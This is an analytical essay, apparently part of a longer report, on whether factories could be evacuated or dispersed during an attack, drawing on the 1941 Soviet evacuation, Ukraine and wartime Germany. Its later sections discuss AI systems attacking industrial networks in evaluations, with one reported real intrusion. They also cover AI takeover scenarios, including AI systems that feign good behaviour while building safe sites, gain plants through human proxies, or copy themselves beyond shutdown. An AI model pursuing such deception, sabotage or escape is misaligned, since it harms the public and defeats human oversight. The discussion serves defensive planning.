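In a refinery, crude oil passes through a furnace into a tall column, where it separates into lighter and heavier products. Other units then break up the heavy molecules, remove sulphur and blend the results. Hundreds of kilometres of pipe connect the units, and many of them carry heat from one process to the next. A refinery that loses one unit may have to slow down or stop several others.

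Before moving a refinery, crews would have to empty and clean it, because leftover vapour can explode when somebody cuts into a pipe. The heaviest reactor vessels weigh more than 1,000 tonnes and usually travel by water. Pumps, compressors and the smaller vessels could go by road or rail. Most of the pipework would be quicker to build new than to cut up, label and fit together again. Chemical plants present the same difficulties, and some contain poisonous materials as well as flammable ones.

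Companies sometimes move process plants in peacetime. In the early 2000s the Chinese steelmaker Shagang bought a steelworks in Dortmund, and about 1,000 Chinese workers took it apart and shipped it to China for rebuilding. Companies also buy and sell second-hand chemical plants internationally. So an owner with enough time can move a connected plant. But dismantling the Dortmund works took most of a year, whereas the best-placed Soviet site in 1941 had about four months between the invasion and the Germans' arrival.

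### What could still leave by truck

A lot of modern industry is at least as mobile as the machine shops of 1941. One computer-controlled machine tool can do the work of several older machines, so a factory needs fewer of them for the same output. Most computer-controlled tools weigh between a few tonnes and a few tens of tonnes, and need a flat, solid floor, electricity and compressed air. Technicians have to level and recalibrate them after a move, which usually takes days. Their computers are a new weakness, because moving a machine doesn't remove an attacker that has already got into its software.

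Small drone production is even easier to move. Workers assemble the drones on benches with soldering irons, 3D printers and simple test equipment, and a small workshop could fit into a few vans. Ammunition filling can also move, because workers melt or press explosive into shell bodies with fairly simple equipment. It mainly needs land far enough from buildings that an accident would not kill people nearby.

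Some power equipment already travels on wheels or in containers. Manufacturers mount turbines based on aircraft engines on trailers, and one such set produces about 30 MW. Matching a 1,000 MW power station would take about 33 of them, plus a great deal of fuel, but a few could keep an important factory running. The European Commission says the EU has delivered 9,500 generators and 7,200 transformers to Ukraine through its civil protection scheme since the full-scale invasion. At those numbers, most of the transformers must be small units for local networks, which are much easier to move in bulk than a few giant units.

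But the mobile plants mostly do the last stages of production. A drone workshop needs motors, batteries and chips. A filling plant needs explosive from a chemical works and steel shell bodies. The Soviet arms factories also depended on mines, furnaces and power stations, but they did not need chip factories. A country that moved all its machine shops and drone workshops in time could still run out of chips or electricity within months, and it could not quickly replace the plants that supplied them.

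In the table, the times for drones, ammunition, mobile turbines and refineries are rough estimates.

| Plant | What moves | What stays | Time to reinstall or replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine shop | Nearly all machines, with their operators | Building and power supply | Weeks to months; 57 days from final order to first tank for the main Moscow tank group in 1941 |
| Drone assembly, ammunition filling | Nearly everything | Suppliers; safe land for explosives | Days to weeks |
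| Truck-mounted turbine | Everything | Fuel supply | Days to weeks |
| Steelworks | Rolling mills, presses, motors | Blast furnaces, coke ovens | Most of a year just to dismantle, in the Dortmund case |
| Refinery or chemical works | Pumps, compressors, some vessels | Most pipework, tanks and foundations | Probably years |
| Advanced fab | Production machines, in thousands of crates | Clean room, isolated floor, supply lines | 18 months to prepare the building in Ireland; up to six months to install a new type of scanner; then months of testing |
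| Gas- or coal-fired power station | Turbines, generators, transformers | Boilers, cooling, buildings, fuel connections | About a year to ship the parts from Vilnius; several years for a new large gas turbine |
| Large power transformer | The whole unit, on special transport | Foundations and grid connections | About two and a half years on average for a new one, up to four for the largest |
| Nuclear power station | Almost nothing | Reactor, used fuel, cooling system | Usually well over five years to build a new one |

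## Moving a plant and restarting it in time

In 1941, dismantling a factory was usually the quick part of moving it. According to Kostyrchenko's *The Aviation Industry of the USSR*, crews took apart two aircraft plants at Zaporizhzhia in four days and cleared the equipment within eleven. Workers at a plant in Taganrog dismantled it in three days. These are probably among the best cases, since the account dwells on heroic efforts. But the aircraft plants travelled up to 5,000 km, some journeys took as long as four months, and workers still had to get the machines running on arrival.

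### One factory's move

The Stalin car works in Moscow (ZIS) built lorries for the army. In *Evacuation of Moscow Automobile Plant named after Stalin during Great Patriotic War*, Pyankov and Sushkov (2024) use archival records to trace the plant's move almost day by day.

ZIS's managers first had to find somewhere to move the plant. No single site in the east had enough buildings and electricity for all of it, so on 16 July the responsible ministry proposed splitting it among factories in the Urals and western Siberia. Nine days later the state planning agency replied that aircraft, weapons and ammunition plants had already claimed the important factories there. In August ZIS sent two engineers to inspect some customs warehouses in Ulyanovsk, on the Volga, but the foreign trade ministry did not want to give them up. The State Defence Committee finally approved the move to Ulyanovsk on 11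 October, 87 days after the first proposal.

Dismantling and loading began on the night of 15 October. For the first few days there were too few wagons. Between 18 and 20 October the plant had only 60 to 69 a day, when the plan was to load 150 to 240. From 22 October to 4 November the plant had more wagons every day than the plan required, but the crews never met the plan. They loaded an average of about 177 a day, roughly 60% of the target. Pyankov and Sushkov blame the difficulty of loading heavy equipment and the overloaded Moscow rail junction.

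By mid-November wagons were scarce again. Officials told the government that plants often got wagons because their agents were good at finding them, not because the plants were important.

Some trains leaving Moscow stood for 10 to 16 days on the city's ring railway or 50 to 100 km outside it. By 5 December, seven weeks after loading began, 5,747 wagons had left the plant, but only about 980, or one in six, had reached a destination in the east. Some equipment went by barge, but the rivers froze before it arrived. Nobody could unload two of the barges until a tractor came to haul the machinery to the nearest station.

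The committee did not settle the final destinations until 30 November, when most of the equipment was already on the way. It divided ZIS among four towns. The workshops in Shadrinsk were to occupy a textile factory, a garrison club and some grain stores. In Ulyanovsk the foreign trade ministry had still not emptied its warehouses. The plant's boilers were still in Moscow in December. The first products planned for the new sites were shells and fuses, which are much simpler than lorries.

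In January 1942, as the Germans retreated from Moscow, Stalin approved a plan to build lorries there again. By the director's count, ZIS had sent away 12,800 pieces of equipment in 7,708 wagons, and 4,500 pieces came back, some of which had never reached the east.

### Trains in both directions

The railways were in trouble before the evacuation reached its peak. *Effectiveness of the work of the People's Commissariat of Railways* (Raisman, 2026) cites an army document from early August 1941, when 40,000 wagons of military freight were in transit on any day. In early September, the armies needed about 6,600 wagons and tank wagons for food, ammunition and fuel.

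According to the document, this jam happened because the high command had to approve every change of route, even though the front kept moving. The evacuation did not cause it. Officials also lost track of trains. Two trains carrying tanks from the Kirov works spent several days going round between Vitebsk, Orsha and Smolensk without unloading. The army's transport directorate did not know where ten of one division's 26 trains were.

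But the evacuation took wagons that the army wanted. In the first two weeks of the war, officials in Moldavia used 3,050 wagons to remove property, mostly agricultural goods. Raisman equates this to about 160 military trains. In July a shortage of wagons held up an airborne corps near Odessa. Troop trains also delayed the evacuation because they had priority, and evacuation trains sometimes waited on sidings for days, according to the Stockholm School of Economics brief.

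Distance was another problem. Harrison points out that a train that went too far east could not return in time for the next load, but the front might catch up with it if it stopped too soon.

Some wagons could not be reused soon after they arrived because nobody had unloaded them. Three that reached Orenburg on 1 December waited 11 days to be unloaded. Inspectors in Yaroslavl found 204 wagons that had stood for more than ten days, including seven that were still loaded after more than a hundred days. At the end of December the government abolished its evacuation council and moved its staff to a new committee for unloading.

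Meanwhile Moscow ran short of coal. In February 1942 the city's leaders reported that civilian industry had stopped and that even arms production was struggling. Raisman attributes this to the railways' poor preparation for war, but the documents contain at least as much evidence of poor administration. The government had sent some of Moscow's coal to other cities, and Moscow had no central system for distributing fuel. It would be wrong to blame the shortage mainly on evacuation trains.

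### Fast and slow restarts

The fastest restarts took only weeks. The Kharkiv tractor factory left in October 1941 and was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, according to Harrison. He also retells a manager's story about a heavy press in Chelyabinsk, which a plant needed to stamp parts for tank turrets. Setting it up would normally have taken four to six months, but the crew had it running within a fortnight. The managers brought in camp beds and food so that the crew could work without the usual breaks. It also helped that the concrete foundations were already in place.

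Other plants were short of workers. Some that moved in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had none. ZIS had planned to move 15,000 employees, but fewer than 7,000 went.

Unlike most destinations, Kuibyshev, on the Volga, already had three aircraft factories under construction, spare power and a large prison camp that supplied labour. *Bezymyanka* (Repinetskiy, 2021) reports that even there, crews had to put machines in unfinished buildings or on the ground. The factories then recruited women and teenagers, whose lack of training caused production problems.

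The move cost a great deal of output. Had aircraft production stayed at its third-quarter rate of about 2,200 a month, instead of falling to about 1,000, the factories would have built about 3,600 more aircraft by the end of 1941:

(2,200 − 1,000) × 3 = 3,600

Moving caused only part of that loss, since metal and power were also short. In December the front received only 600 aircraft, the fewest in any month of the war. Monthly supplies of T-34 and KV tanks fell from 540 to 400, according to Harrison.

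The aircraft ministry had tried to prevent this by moving plants in stages, and the government had planned the same for the tank industry. Moscow's Plant No. 1 was to send its MiG-3 fighter line to Kuibyshev first and keep building Il-2 attack aircraft in Moscow until fighter production restarted. Kostyrchenko writes that moving in stages kept production steady, but his own monthly figures show that production had collapsed by November.

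### Was every move worth its wagons?

Raisman thinks the Soviet government should have moved mainly people and a few priority arms plants, and disabled the remaining plants before the Germans arrived. She estimates that this would have more than halved the demand for wagons, leaving more for troops, especially during the battle of Moscow. Soviet industry could build over 10,000 machine tools a quarter, so she thinks it could have replaced the machines left behind, many of which were obsolete.

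Her argument is good where the wagons carried farm goods or textiles, as many of those in Moldavia and Yaroslavl did. It is weaker for large factories. Not all of ZIS's 12,800 pieces of equipment were machine tools, but replacing the equipment of even a few such plants could have taken months of the whole country's machine-tool production, which was then falling.

Other historians judge the evacuation more favourably. Mukhin agrees that it was improvised and full of mistakes, and thinks that organisational errors delayed the mass removal of arms plants until October. He still calls it an outstanding achievement, without which the Soviet Union would have had no chance of winning. Harrison doubts that it even makes sense to ask whether the evacuation could have been more efficient. In his view, the important thing was that it happened. Pyankov and Sushkov admit that moving ZIS can seem not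 worth it in hindsight, but argue that losing the plant and its skilled workers along with Moscow would have been irreparable.

Raisman would also have moved the most important arms plants, so the disagreement is narrower than it looks. Settling the rest would require estimating how many troop trains each evacuated factory displaced and what those troops might have achieved. The Stockholm brief lists how the railways handled troops and evacuated factories at the same time as a question historians still have to answer.

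### What a modern move would depend on

Most of a modern machine shop could go by lorry, which avoids some of the trouble of 1941. A lorry goes straight from one building to another, and its driver can change route after a phone call. But a fleet can carry only so much. If a lorry holds about as much as a Soviet wagon, 300 lorries each making a round trip in four days could move 75 loads a day. A plant the size of ZIS would take them 103 days to move. The Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 enterprises, though few were as big as ZIS.

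Very heavy pieces need special trailers and cranes, which are scarce even in peacetime. If many plants moved at once, they would probably have to wait for this equipment, as Soviet plants waited for rail wagons. An oversized load also normally needs a permit for a particular route. A government could waive the permit in an emergency, but engineers would still have to check that the bridges could bear the weight.

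Ports and railways now track freight with software, which gives an attacker a new way to cause delay. In June 2017 the NotPetya malware spread through the computers of the shipping company Maersk and disrupted port terminals on several continents. Maersk needed about ten days to rebuild its network. In 1941 bad record-keeping was enough to lose trainloads of tanks. An AI attacker with access to freight systems could cause the same confusion on purpose, for instance by swapping the destinations of containers. Drivers and dispatchers could fall back on paper and telephones, but they would move much less.

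Like fabs, some other plants need the machine manufacturers' engineers to reinstall their equipment. There are only enough of these engineers for the usual small number of installations, so they could not serve hundreds of factories at once, and many live in other countries.

Some machines cannot run without the manufacturer's permission. Several makers of advanced machine tools fit a sensor that locks the machine after a move until the company unlocks it. The lock is meant to stop buyers from secretly passing the machine on to a country under export controls, but it would also hinder a factory being moved to escape an attack. Other equipment checks its licence over the internet, so a plant that had cut its connections to keep out an attacker would have to reconnect or stay idle. It is unclear how many machines have such locks, so a planner would have to check each important one.

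### Four plants against the clock

The table applies the two tests for moving a plant, *W* ≥ *D* and *D* + *T* + *R* ≤ *C*, to four invented plants. It lists the days needed to dismantle (*D*), transport (*T*) and restart (*R*) each plant, and the days its customers can wait (*C*). All these times are assumptions, although the fab's restart time builds on the real installations described earlier.

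The 45 days of warning are close to what the Zaporizhstal steelworks had in 1941. One day is a generous estimate of the warning before a missile or drone strike.

| Plant | *D* | *T* | *R* | *D* + *T* + *R* | *C* | With 45 days | With one day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine shop | 6 | 2 | 14 | 22 | 30 | Succeeds | Saves 10 of 60 machines |
| Drone assembly line | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 | 14 | Succeeds | Succeeds |
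| Transformer works | 40 | 15 | 240 | 295 | 365 | Succeeds narrowly | Fails |
| Fab | 60 | 30 | 810 | 900 | 120 | Fails | Fails |

All four fail against an attack that comes without warning, as a software attack can, because even the drone line takes half a day to load. If the machines survived such an attack, restoring their software on the spot would usually be quicker than moving them.

**Machine shop.** The shop has 60 machines and five crews, and each crew can disconnect and load two machines a day:

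*D* = 60 / (5 × 2) = 6 days

The drive takes two days. Setting the machines down takes another six, and levelling and testing them takes eight, so *R* is 14. The total is 22 days, eight fewer than the customers' 30 days of stock. With one day's warning the crews could save ten machines, and saving them all would take 30 crews.

The result depends mostly on having an empty hall with enough power. If the owner starts looking for one only when the warning comes, and takes 87 days to find it, as ZIS did, the crews would start dismantling the plant six weeks after the attack.

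With a hall ready, the owner could use the extra warning to move the shop in two halves. Each half needs three days to load, two to travel and eleven to set up and test, so the first half is working again on day 16. The crews then finish loading the second half by day 19, well within the 45 days. The shop never stops completely and loses the equivalent of 16 days of full production instead of 22.

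Workers can pack the drone assembly line into vans in 12 hours, so one day's warning leaves 12 hours to spare. The speed of the decision matters most, because the line may be lost if the manager has to wait until the next morning for permission. The move also works only if the vans are already there and suppliers can find the new address.

**Transformer works.** This factory makes large power transformers. It has winding machines, ovens for drying insulation, cranes that can lift several hundred tonnes and a hall for high-voltage tests. Dismantling it would take 40 of the 45 days available, so a week's delay in starting would mean losing part of the plant. Restarting it would take 240 days, provided a hall with suitable cranes already exists.

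*C* decides whether the move is worthwhile. Transformers last for decades, so a country with an intact grid might manage for a year without this factory, and the move would succeed with 70 days to spare. If the attacker is also destroying transformers and the spares last 60 days, the factory will restart 235 days too late:

295 − 60 = 235 days

In that case it might be better to keep the factory running as long as possible and accept the risk of losing it.

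**Fab.** The fab has 500 machines. Engineers need ten days to drain the chemicals and purge the gases, and can then pack ten machines a day:

*D* = 10 + 500 / 10 = 60 days

With 45 days' warning they would leave 150 machines behind. But even if they got everything out, the fab would restart far too late. If builders start on the day of the order and take 18 months, as in Ireland, the building will be ready on day 540. Allowing six months each for installation and testing gives

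540 + 180 + 180 = 900 days

against 120 days of chips in stock. An empty fab building at the destination would cut this to

60 + 30 + 180 + 180 = 450 days

which is still almost four times too long. Suppose the engineers then worked as fast as the crew in Chelyabinsk and installed everything in a tenth of the usual time. The total would be 288 days, and 180 of those would be for testing. Extra shifts would do little to shorten that part, because the test wafers already move through the line day and night.

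## Whether anywhere would be out of reach

The four invented plants all had somewhere to be moved to. A real evacuation needs a hinterland, which is territory that the attacker cannot reach and that has room, power, labour and transport for the relocated plants. The Soviet Union had one in the Urals in 1941. Whether a country would have one in an AI attack depends mainly on whether the attacker uses ground forces, missiles or software.

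### What made the Urals safe

Chelyabinsk, where the Kirov works sent its machines, is about 1,500 km east of Moscow. The main German bomber, the twin-engined Heinkel 111, could not carry bombs that far from the front and get home. Germany began developing a four-engined "Ural bomber" in the mid-1930s but cancelled it in 1937. Cities closer to the front were less safe. In June 1943 German bombers repeatedly raided the car works in Gorky, about 400 km east of Moscow, and wrecked much of the plant. Repairs took around 100 days.

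Industry in the Urals was safe because German bombers lacked the range to reach it, and secrecy had little to do with it. According to the Stockholm School of Economics brief, John Scott, an American engineer who had worked as a welder in Magnitogorsk, used open sources to compile a huge report on Soviet heavy industry east of the Volga in 1943. German analysts could presumably have learned much of the same information.

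The front also stopped far short of the Urals. By December 1941 the German army was about 1,000 km from its starting line and short of fuel, winter clothing and trains. A Soviet counter-offensive then pushed it back from Moscow. When it reached Stalingrad the next year, it was still more than 1,000 km from Magnitogorsk. An AI force would have supply problems too, because robots need power and spare parts, which become harder to deliver the further the robots advance.

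Finally, the Urals already had heavy industry. Magnitogorsk's first blast furnace started up in 1932, and the Chelyabinsk tractor factory opened in 1933. According to the Stockholm brief, Soviet military planners had also been listing border factories to move to prepared sites in the interior since the 1920s. This seems to contradict Harrison's account, in which there was no evacuation plan in 1941. But the brief also says the pre-war plans did not cover a disaster on the scale of the invasion, so the lists were probably of little use by then. The factories built in the 1930s were much more useful, and had taken about a decade to build.

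### Ukraine has no region out of range

Ukraine is about 1,300 km across, and Russia's cruise missiles and larger attack drones can fly farther. In August 2025 Russian missiles hit an American-owned electronics factory in Mukachevo, in the far west of the country near the Hungarian border.

Firms still move to Zakarpattia. Ukrinform's *Бізнес обирає Закарпаття для релокації через відносну безпеку* (2026) gives its relative safety as one reason, along with the lack of a curfew and the nearby EU border. The region is safer. Artillery and most glide bombs reach less than 100 km, so only long-range weapons can hit a factory in western Ukraine, and the Russian army is very unlikely to capture it.

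The Ukrainian government began helping firms to relocate in 2022. By 26 September of that year, 745 had moved and 558 of those were working again, according to the Ministry of Economy's *558 Relocated Enterprises Have Already Resumed Work in Safe Regions* (2022). Ukrinform's *In Ukraine, 800 enterprises relocated* reports that about a year into the war 800 had moved and 623 were working again, so most of the moves came in the first seven months. More than 650 other firms had dropped their plans to move because Ukraine had retaken territory.

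These totals are not comparable with the 1,500 Soviet enterprises because they include wholesalers, which can move with a few lorries and a new lease. According to Ukraine's Ministry of Economy, more than 40% of the relocated firms that had restarted were in wholesale or retail trade, and about 30% were in manufacturing. If those shares held for the later total, fewer than 200 of the 623 firms were manufacturers.

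More recent figures are larger but even less useful, because they count changes of registered address. Donetsk Regional State Administration's *Business Relocation from Donetsk Region* (2026) reports that 10,602 businesses had re-registered outside the region by April 2026, 8,219 of them sole traders. Censor.net's *Релокація бізнесу в Україні* reports 12,920 moves across the country in 2025. One of the largest companies on its list, the operator of the Kurakhove coal-fired power station, re-registered from Donetsk region to Zaporizhzhia region. The power station stayed where it was, and Russian forces had captured the area by early 2025.

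Most of the Donetsk businesses also moved to places well within Russian range. Nearly 82% are now in the city of Kyiv or in five regions, three of which have fighting on or close to their territory. A fourth is Kyiv region, where the economy ministry says the war has damaged more than 1,000 enterprises, though some of that damage probably dates from the Russian occupation of part of the region in early 2022. The relocated businesses escaped capture but are still exposed to drones and missiles.

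The safest option is to produce abroad. In a survey that Censor.net cites, 78% of Ukrainian arms producers had moved production, technology rights or research offices to other countries, or planned to. For 89%, security was a main reason, but 61% also mentioned being unable to export from Ukraine. The survey doesn't show how many have moved a production line.

Poland, one of the favourite destinations for relocated industry, is within easy range of Russian missiles. Factories there are safer because Russia would risk a war with NATO by attacking them. Such deterrence works on a government because it has cities and an army to lose, so it might not work on an AI system outside human control. It would also be useless if nobody could tell who had launched the attack.

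Ukrainian drones have reached the Urals, where the Soviet Union moved industry in 1941 to keep it safe. In December 2022 they hit the Engels air base, about 600 km from Ukraine. By July 2025 they had hit an arms plant in Izhevsk, about 1,300 km away on the western edge of the Urals. In October 2025 they flew about 2,000 km to a refinery in Tyumen, east of the mountains, although local officials said they did no damage. Their range had more than tripled in under three years. If a government spent a decade building up a new industrial region, the region could be within range before the work was finished.

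Still, these long-range drones do not do the kind of damage that German bombers did in Gorky, because they typically carry tens of kilograms of explosive, whereas a Heinkel could carry about two tonnes. But a drone can fly straight at a transformer or a refinery column, so a small warhead can stop a plant for weeks. If an AI system took over a large arsenal of drones and missiles, moving plants away from the launch sites would reduce the number and weight of the weapons that arrived, but it would not put the plants out of reach.

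### What AI systems have done in simulated attacks

Distance offers no protection against simultaneous sabotage, because an intruder can reach a connected plant from anywhere. The danger depends on how many plants an AI system could break into by itself. The best public evidence on this comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models on simulated networks.

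One of AISI's simulations, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that AISI estimates would take human experts 20 hours. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. It completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts a month later.

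The second simulation, "Cooling Tower", is closer to a factory. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes it as a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed in April because it got stuck in the part of the network that resembles ordinary office computing, so the failure revealed little about whether it could handle industrial controls. In May it completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

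*CritBench* (Keppler, Gstür and Hagenmeyer, 2026) tested that ability more directly, using models from 2025 and early 2026 in a simulated electrical substation. The models were good at reading configuration files and network records, but much worse at changing the state of live equipment unless the researchers gave them specialised tools.

None of these results measures how likely an AI is to break into a real steelworks. AISI gave the model access to the network at the start and told it to attack, whereas real attackers have to get in first. The networks were small and had no staff or software defending them. The model was also not penalised for setting off alarms, which can end a real attack.

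According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work in the failed attempt on the Mexican water utility's controls and identified the link to them within hours, although the attackers had shown no earlier interest in the controls.

Newer models are stronger. OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can find and exploit unknown flaws in "many well-protected systems" without a person guiding each step. The security company Irregular tested Astra on real software and hardware, with OpenAI's cooperation. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, but none in the hardest category. Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities did not extend to fully hardened targets. Both statements may be true, since a system can be well protected without being fully hardened. Many factories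 are neither well protected nor fully hardened, which is the important point for a planner.

Cost will not limit this kind of attack much. A full-length attempt at one of AISI's simulations cost about $85 with two of Anthropic's older models and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, according to The Decoder. A thousand attempts at $85 would cost $85,000, far less than a single cruise missile. Dubber and Lazar (2025) point out in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* that a weapon such as an armed drone soon runs out of fuel and ammunition, whereas a software agent can copy itself and continue, though it still needs computers to run on. A developer might not be able to switch the agent off, because it could be running on a downloaded model. AISI estimates that the best models anyone can download and run are only four to seven months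 behind the leading closed ones in this field.

### How far one software fault has spread

Two past events show how fast trouble can spread through shared software, and how long recovery takes. Neither involved AI.

On 27 June 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Western governments attribute to Russian military intelligence, spread from an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. Most of the infected computers were in Ukraine, but multinational companies with Ukrainian offices spread it through their networks to other countries. It stopped production at a chocolate factory in Tasmania, about 15,000 km from Kyiv. The American government estimated the total damage at about $10 billion.

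Recovery took from days to months. Maersk reinstalled about 45,000 computers and 4,000 servers in ten days. The drug company Merck took much longer. A month after the attack, it had restored most of its packaging but was still not making the bulk ingredients for its medicines. NotPetya had wiped computers but left the production machinery intact, so the delay came from restoring the software and records that a drug factory needs to operate.

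On 19 July 2024, the American security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update that made Windows computers crash. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then about 8.5 million computers had failed, according to Microsoft. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and some hospitals postponed operations. Many of the computers could not download a correction because they could not start, so somebody had to repair each one by hand. CrowdStrike reported that 97% of its Windows installations were working again after six days.

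That recovery was probably close to the best possible. The company that caused the fault knew what was wrong, published the fix and had strong reasons to help. An attacker would try to hide the cause and might attack again during the repairs.

### Could an attack happen everywhere at once?

An attack by AI is very unlikely to hit literally everywhere at once, though warnings about AI sometimes suggest it could. The 8.5 million computers in the CrowdStrike failure were less than 1% of all Windows machines, and computers running other systems did not fail. But an attacker could cause a national emergency without stopping every plant.

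One obstacle is that the attacker has to stay hidden in every plant until the chosen day. Suppose each plant has a 1% chance of finding the intruder during the wait, independently of the others. The probability that none of *n* plants finds it is

0.99ⁿ

The chance that no plant raises the alarm is about 37% for 100 plants and less than 1% for 500, so the defenders are more likely to get some warning of a larger attack. But the warning is useful only if the plant that finds the intruder tells the others and they know what to look for. The chances of detection are also not independent if all 500 plants use the same security software, since an intruder it misses at one plant could go unnoticed at all of them.

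Differences between plants also hinder attackers. Two factories can use the same controller for different purposes, because their own engineers program it. To cause a particular kind of damage, an attacker has to learn what each valve and motor does at that site, and a mistake can reveal the intrusion. In 2017 intruders in a Saudi petrochemical plant accidentally triggered a safety shutdown, and the investigation exposed them. This obstacle may not last, because an AI system can read a plant's manuals and drawings much faster than a person can.

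Plants are also becoming more alike in the AI they use. Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK* that organisations which seem independent can share an AI supplier, so that one compromised model or data source affects them all. Two power companies might have different turbines and control rooms but ask the same AI assistant for advice. The risk is a common-cause failure, in which one fault, such as a flaw in shared software, disables many sites together.

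Some plants can continue without their computers. In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by interfering with the control systems of three power companies. The companies restored power within about six hours, largely by sending crews to work the switches by hand. The Norwegian aluminium company Norsk Hydro lost much of its computer network to ransomware in March 2019. It kept its smelters running with more manual work, but the division that shapes aluminium into parts fell to about half of its normal output. Manual operation requires staff who know how to do it and equipment that allows it, and a chip factory could not run this way at all.

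Stopping a plant is also much easier than destroying it. A stopped machine shop can restart once its software is clean. Safety valves, fuses and other mechanical devices limit the damage that false commands can do, but do not always prevent it. Germany's federal cybersecurity office reported in 2014 that intruders had caused massive damage at a steelworks, where a blast furnace could not be shut down properly.

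Some process plants, though, are damaged by stopping. After several hours without power, the metal in an aluminium smelter begins to solidify, and restarting can take months. An attacker could do lasting harm to smelters and blast furnaces by cutting their electricity for long enough, without understanding their controls.

Even if every plant were repairable, there would not be enough people to repair them all at once. Suppose it takes a team of specialists five days to restore a plant, and the country has 100 teams. If 20 plants stop, all of them are working again in five days. If 2,000 stop, the last one has to wait

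(2,000 / 100) × 5 = 100 days

Relocation would make this worse. The same specialists would have to dismantle and reconnect the controls of any plant that moved, and the new site would be just as easy to reach over the network.

### Would an attacker wreck industry it needs?

Because an AI system needs chips and electricity, it might avoid attacking some plants, or prefer to capture them. How much this would protect industry depends on how soon the system could operate without human help.

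Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes the best-known argument that AI systems could win a conflict with humanity. He assumes, for the sake of argument, that AI systems with roughly human abilities are working together against people. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. The copies could earn money, do research and recruit human helpers. Karnofsky accepts that people could shut down the sites that house most of the servers, so the AI systems would first need their own sites, safe from shutdown, where they could run servers and build factories. Until then, they would mostly behave well and wait.

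One reply is that intelligence does not automatically bring power. Kraus (2025) argues in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that even a superhuman system might struggle against billions of people and many other AI systems, some of which could side with humans. Karnofsky's argument depends on the AI systems cooperating with each other, which he assumes without trying to prove.

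Another reply is that an AI system that wrecked the human economy too early would soon lose its own electricity and spare parts. Power stations need fuel, repairs and staff, and without them much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks. Data centres would then stop once their backup generators ran out of fuel. Some people who take the threat seriously answer that a surviving system could run on solar panels and salvaged chips, which can last for decades, and rebuild slowly with a few robots. That might be enough if nobody was left to fight it, but such a system would be very weak while people were still looking for it.

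Karnofsky's scenario largely answers the logistics objection, because his AI systems have their own factories before they attack. Both sides could then agree that a self-interested attacker would probably not destroy the power grid and the chip industry while it depended on them. They disagree about how long that dependence would last, and there is no good evidence on this.

The argument also applies only to an attacker that wants to survive and judges its own needs correctly. Dubber and Lazar worry about AI agents that governments build to attack power, fuel and water systems, perhaps as automatic retaliation if the government is destroyed. They know of no public evidence that anyone has deployed a fully autonomous one. If people lost control of such an agent, it might continue its task even if this destroyed its own power supply. A system could also cause a much larger collapse than it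 intended, because nobody fully understands how industries depend on each other.

A self-interested attacker would have more reason to spare some industries than others. It could do without the defenders' ammunition works and drone workshops, which are among the easiest plants to move. It would have good reasons to keep chip fabs, power stations and transformer works intact, and those are mostly the hardest to move. The attacker would therefore be less likely to destroy the plants that the defenders could not evacuate, but more likely to take them over and use them.

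### If the attacker wants to capture the plant

When the attacker is an advancing force, its wish to capture industry makes moving a plant more valuable. The earlier rule, *p* > *M* / *L*, counts only the defenders' losses. Now let *G* be the benefit to the attacker of running the captured plant, measured in weeks of output. The rule becomes

*p* > *M* / (*L* + *G*)

The hypothetical plant from earlier loses 15 weeks of output by moving and 104 if the attacker takes it. If the attacker would also gain 104 weeks of output, the plant should move once the risk passes about 7%, instead of 14%:

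15 / (104 + 104) ≈ 0.07

If the defenders can wreck the plant's essential parts before they leave, the attacker gains nothing, so *G* is zero and the threshold returns to 14%. But defenders can act too early, as the director of the ferroalloy plant in Zaporizhzhia did.

Some plants might be safer from a long-range strike if they stayed where they are, because the attacker needs the infrastructure around them. A factory that shares a substation with a data centre the AI system depends on might be safer from attacks on its power supply than one in a remote valley. This is speculative, and the protection would end as soon as the system had moved its work elsewhere. It also wouldn't stop the attacker from interfering with the factory's own controls.

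An AI system might not need force to take over a plant. In Karnofsky's scenario, human allies rent servers and buy property for the AI systems, so that the sites officially belong to people and the authorities find it hard to detect the danger. An AI system could gain control of a factory in the same way, through an ordinary sale, and the workers might notice only a new owner. Moving factories inland would not prevent this. An evacuated company that had lost months of income and needed a new building might even be easier to buy.

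## Splitting production among many small sites

Germany tried moving aircraft factories further away before it tried splitting production among many small sites. British raids on Bremen in 1940 and 1941 led the aircraft maker Focke-Wulf to move production to Marienburg in East Prussia and three other towns further from British airfields. American bombers had destroyed the Marienburg plant by October 1943, according to *The Effects of Poor Quality Assurance during German Aviation Manufacturing* (Gallant, 2018). The bombers' range kept growing, so the industry had to make its plants harder to find and the loss of any one of them less serious.

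### How Germany split its aircraft industry

In the 1930s the Air Ministry had already limited most new factory buildings to about 75,000 square feet and spread each plant's buildings over 30 or 40 acres, so that one cluster of bombs would not wreck a whole plant. In 1942 it finished a plan to disperse the entire industry, but the High Command disliked the plan because it was defensive, and the companies thought it would be inefficient and expensive. They did little beyond moving some stores into neighbouring towns.

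The German government issued its general order to disperse in February 1944. In the last week of that month American bombers dropped 3,636 tons of bombs on aircraft plants, according to the US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945). The government then put production under an emergency body called the Fighter Staff. Its chief, Otto Saur, estimated that by 1 March the raids had damaged three quarters of the main airframe factories.

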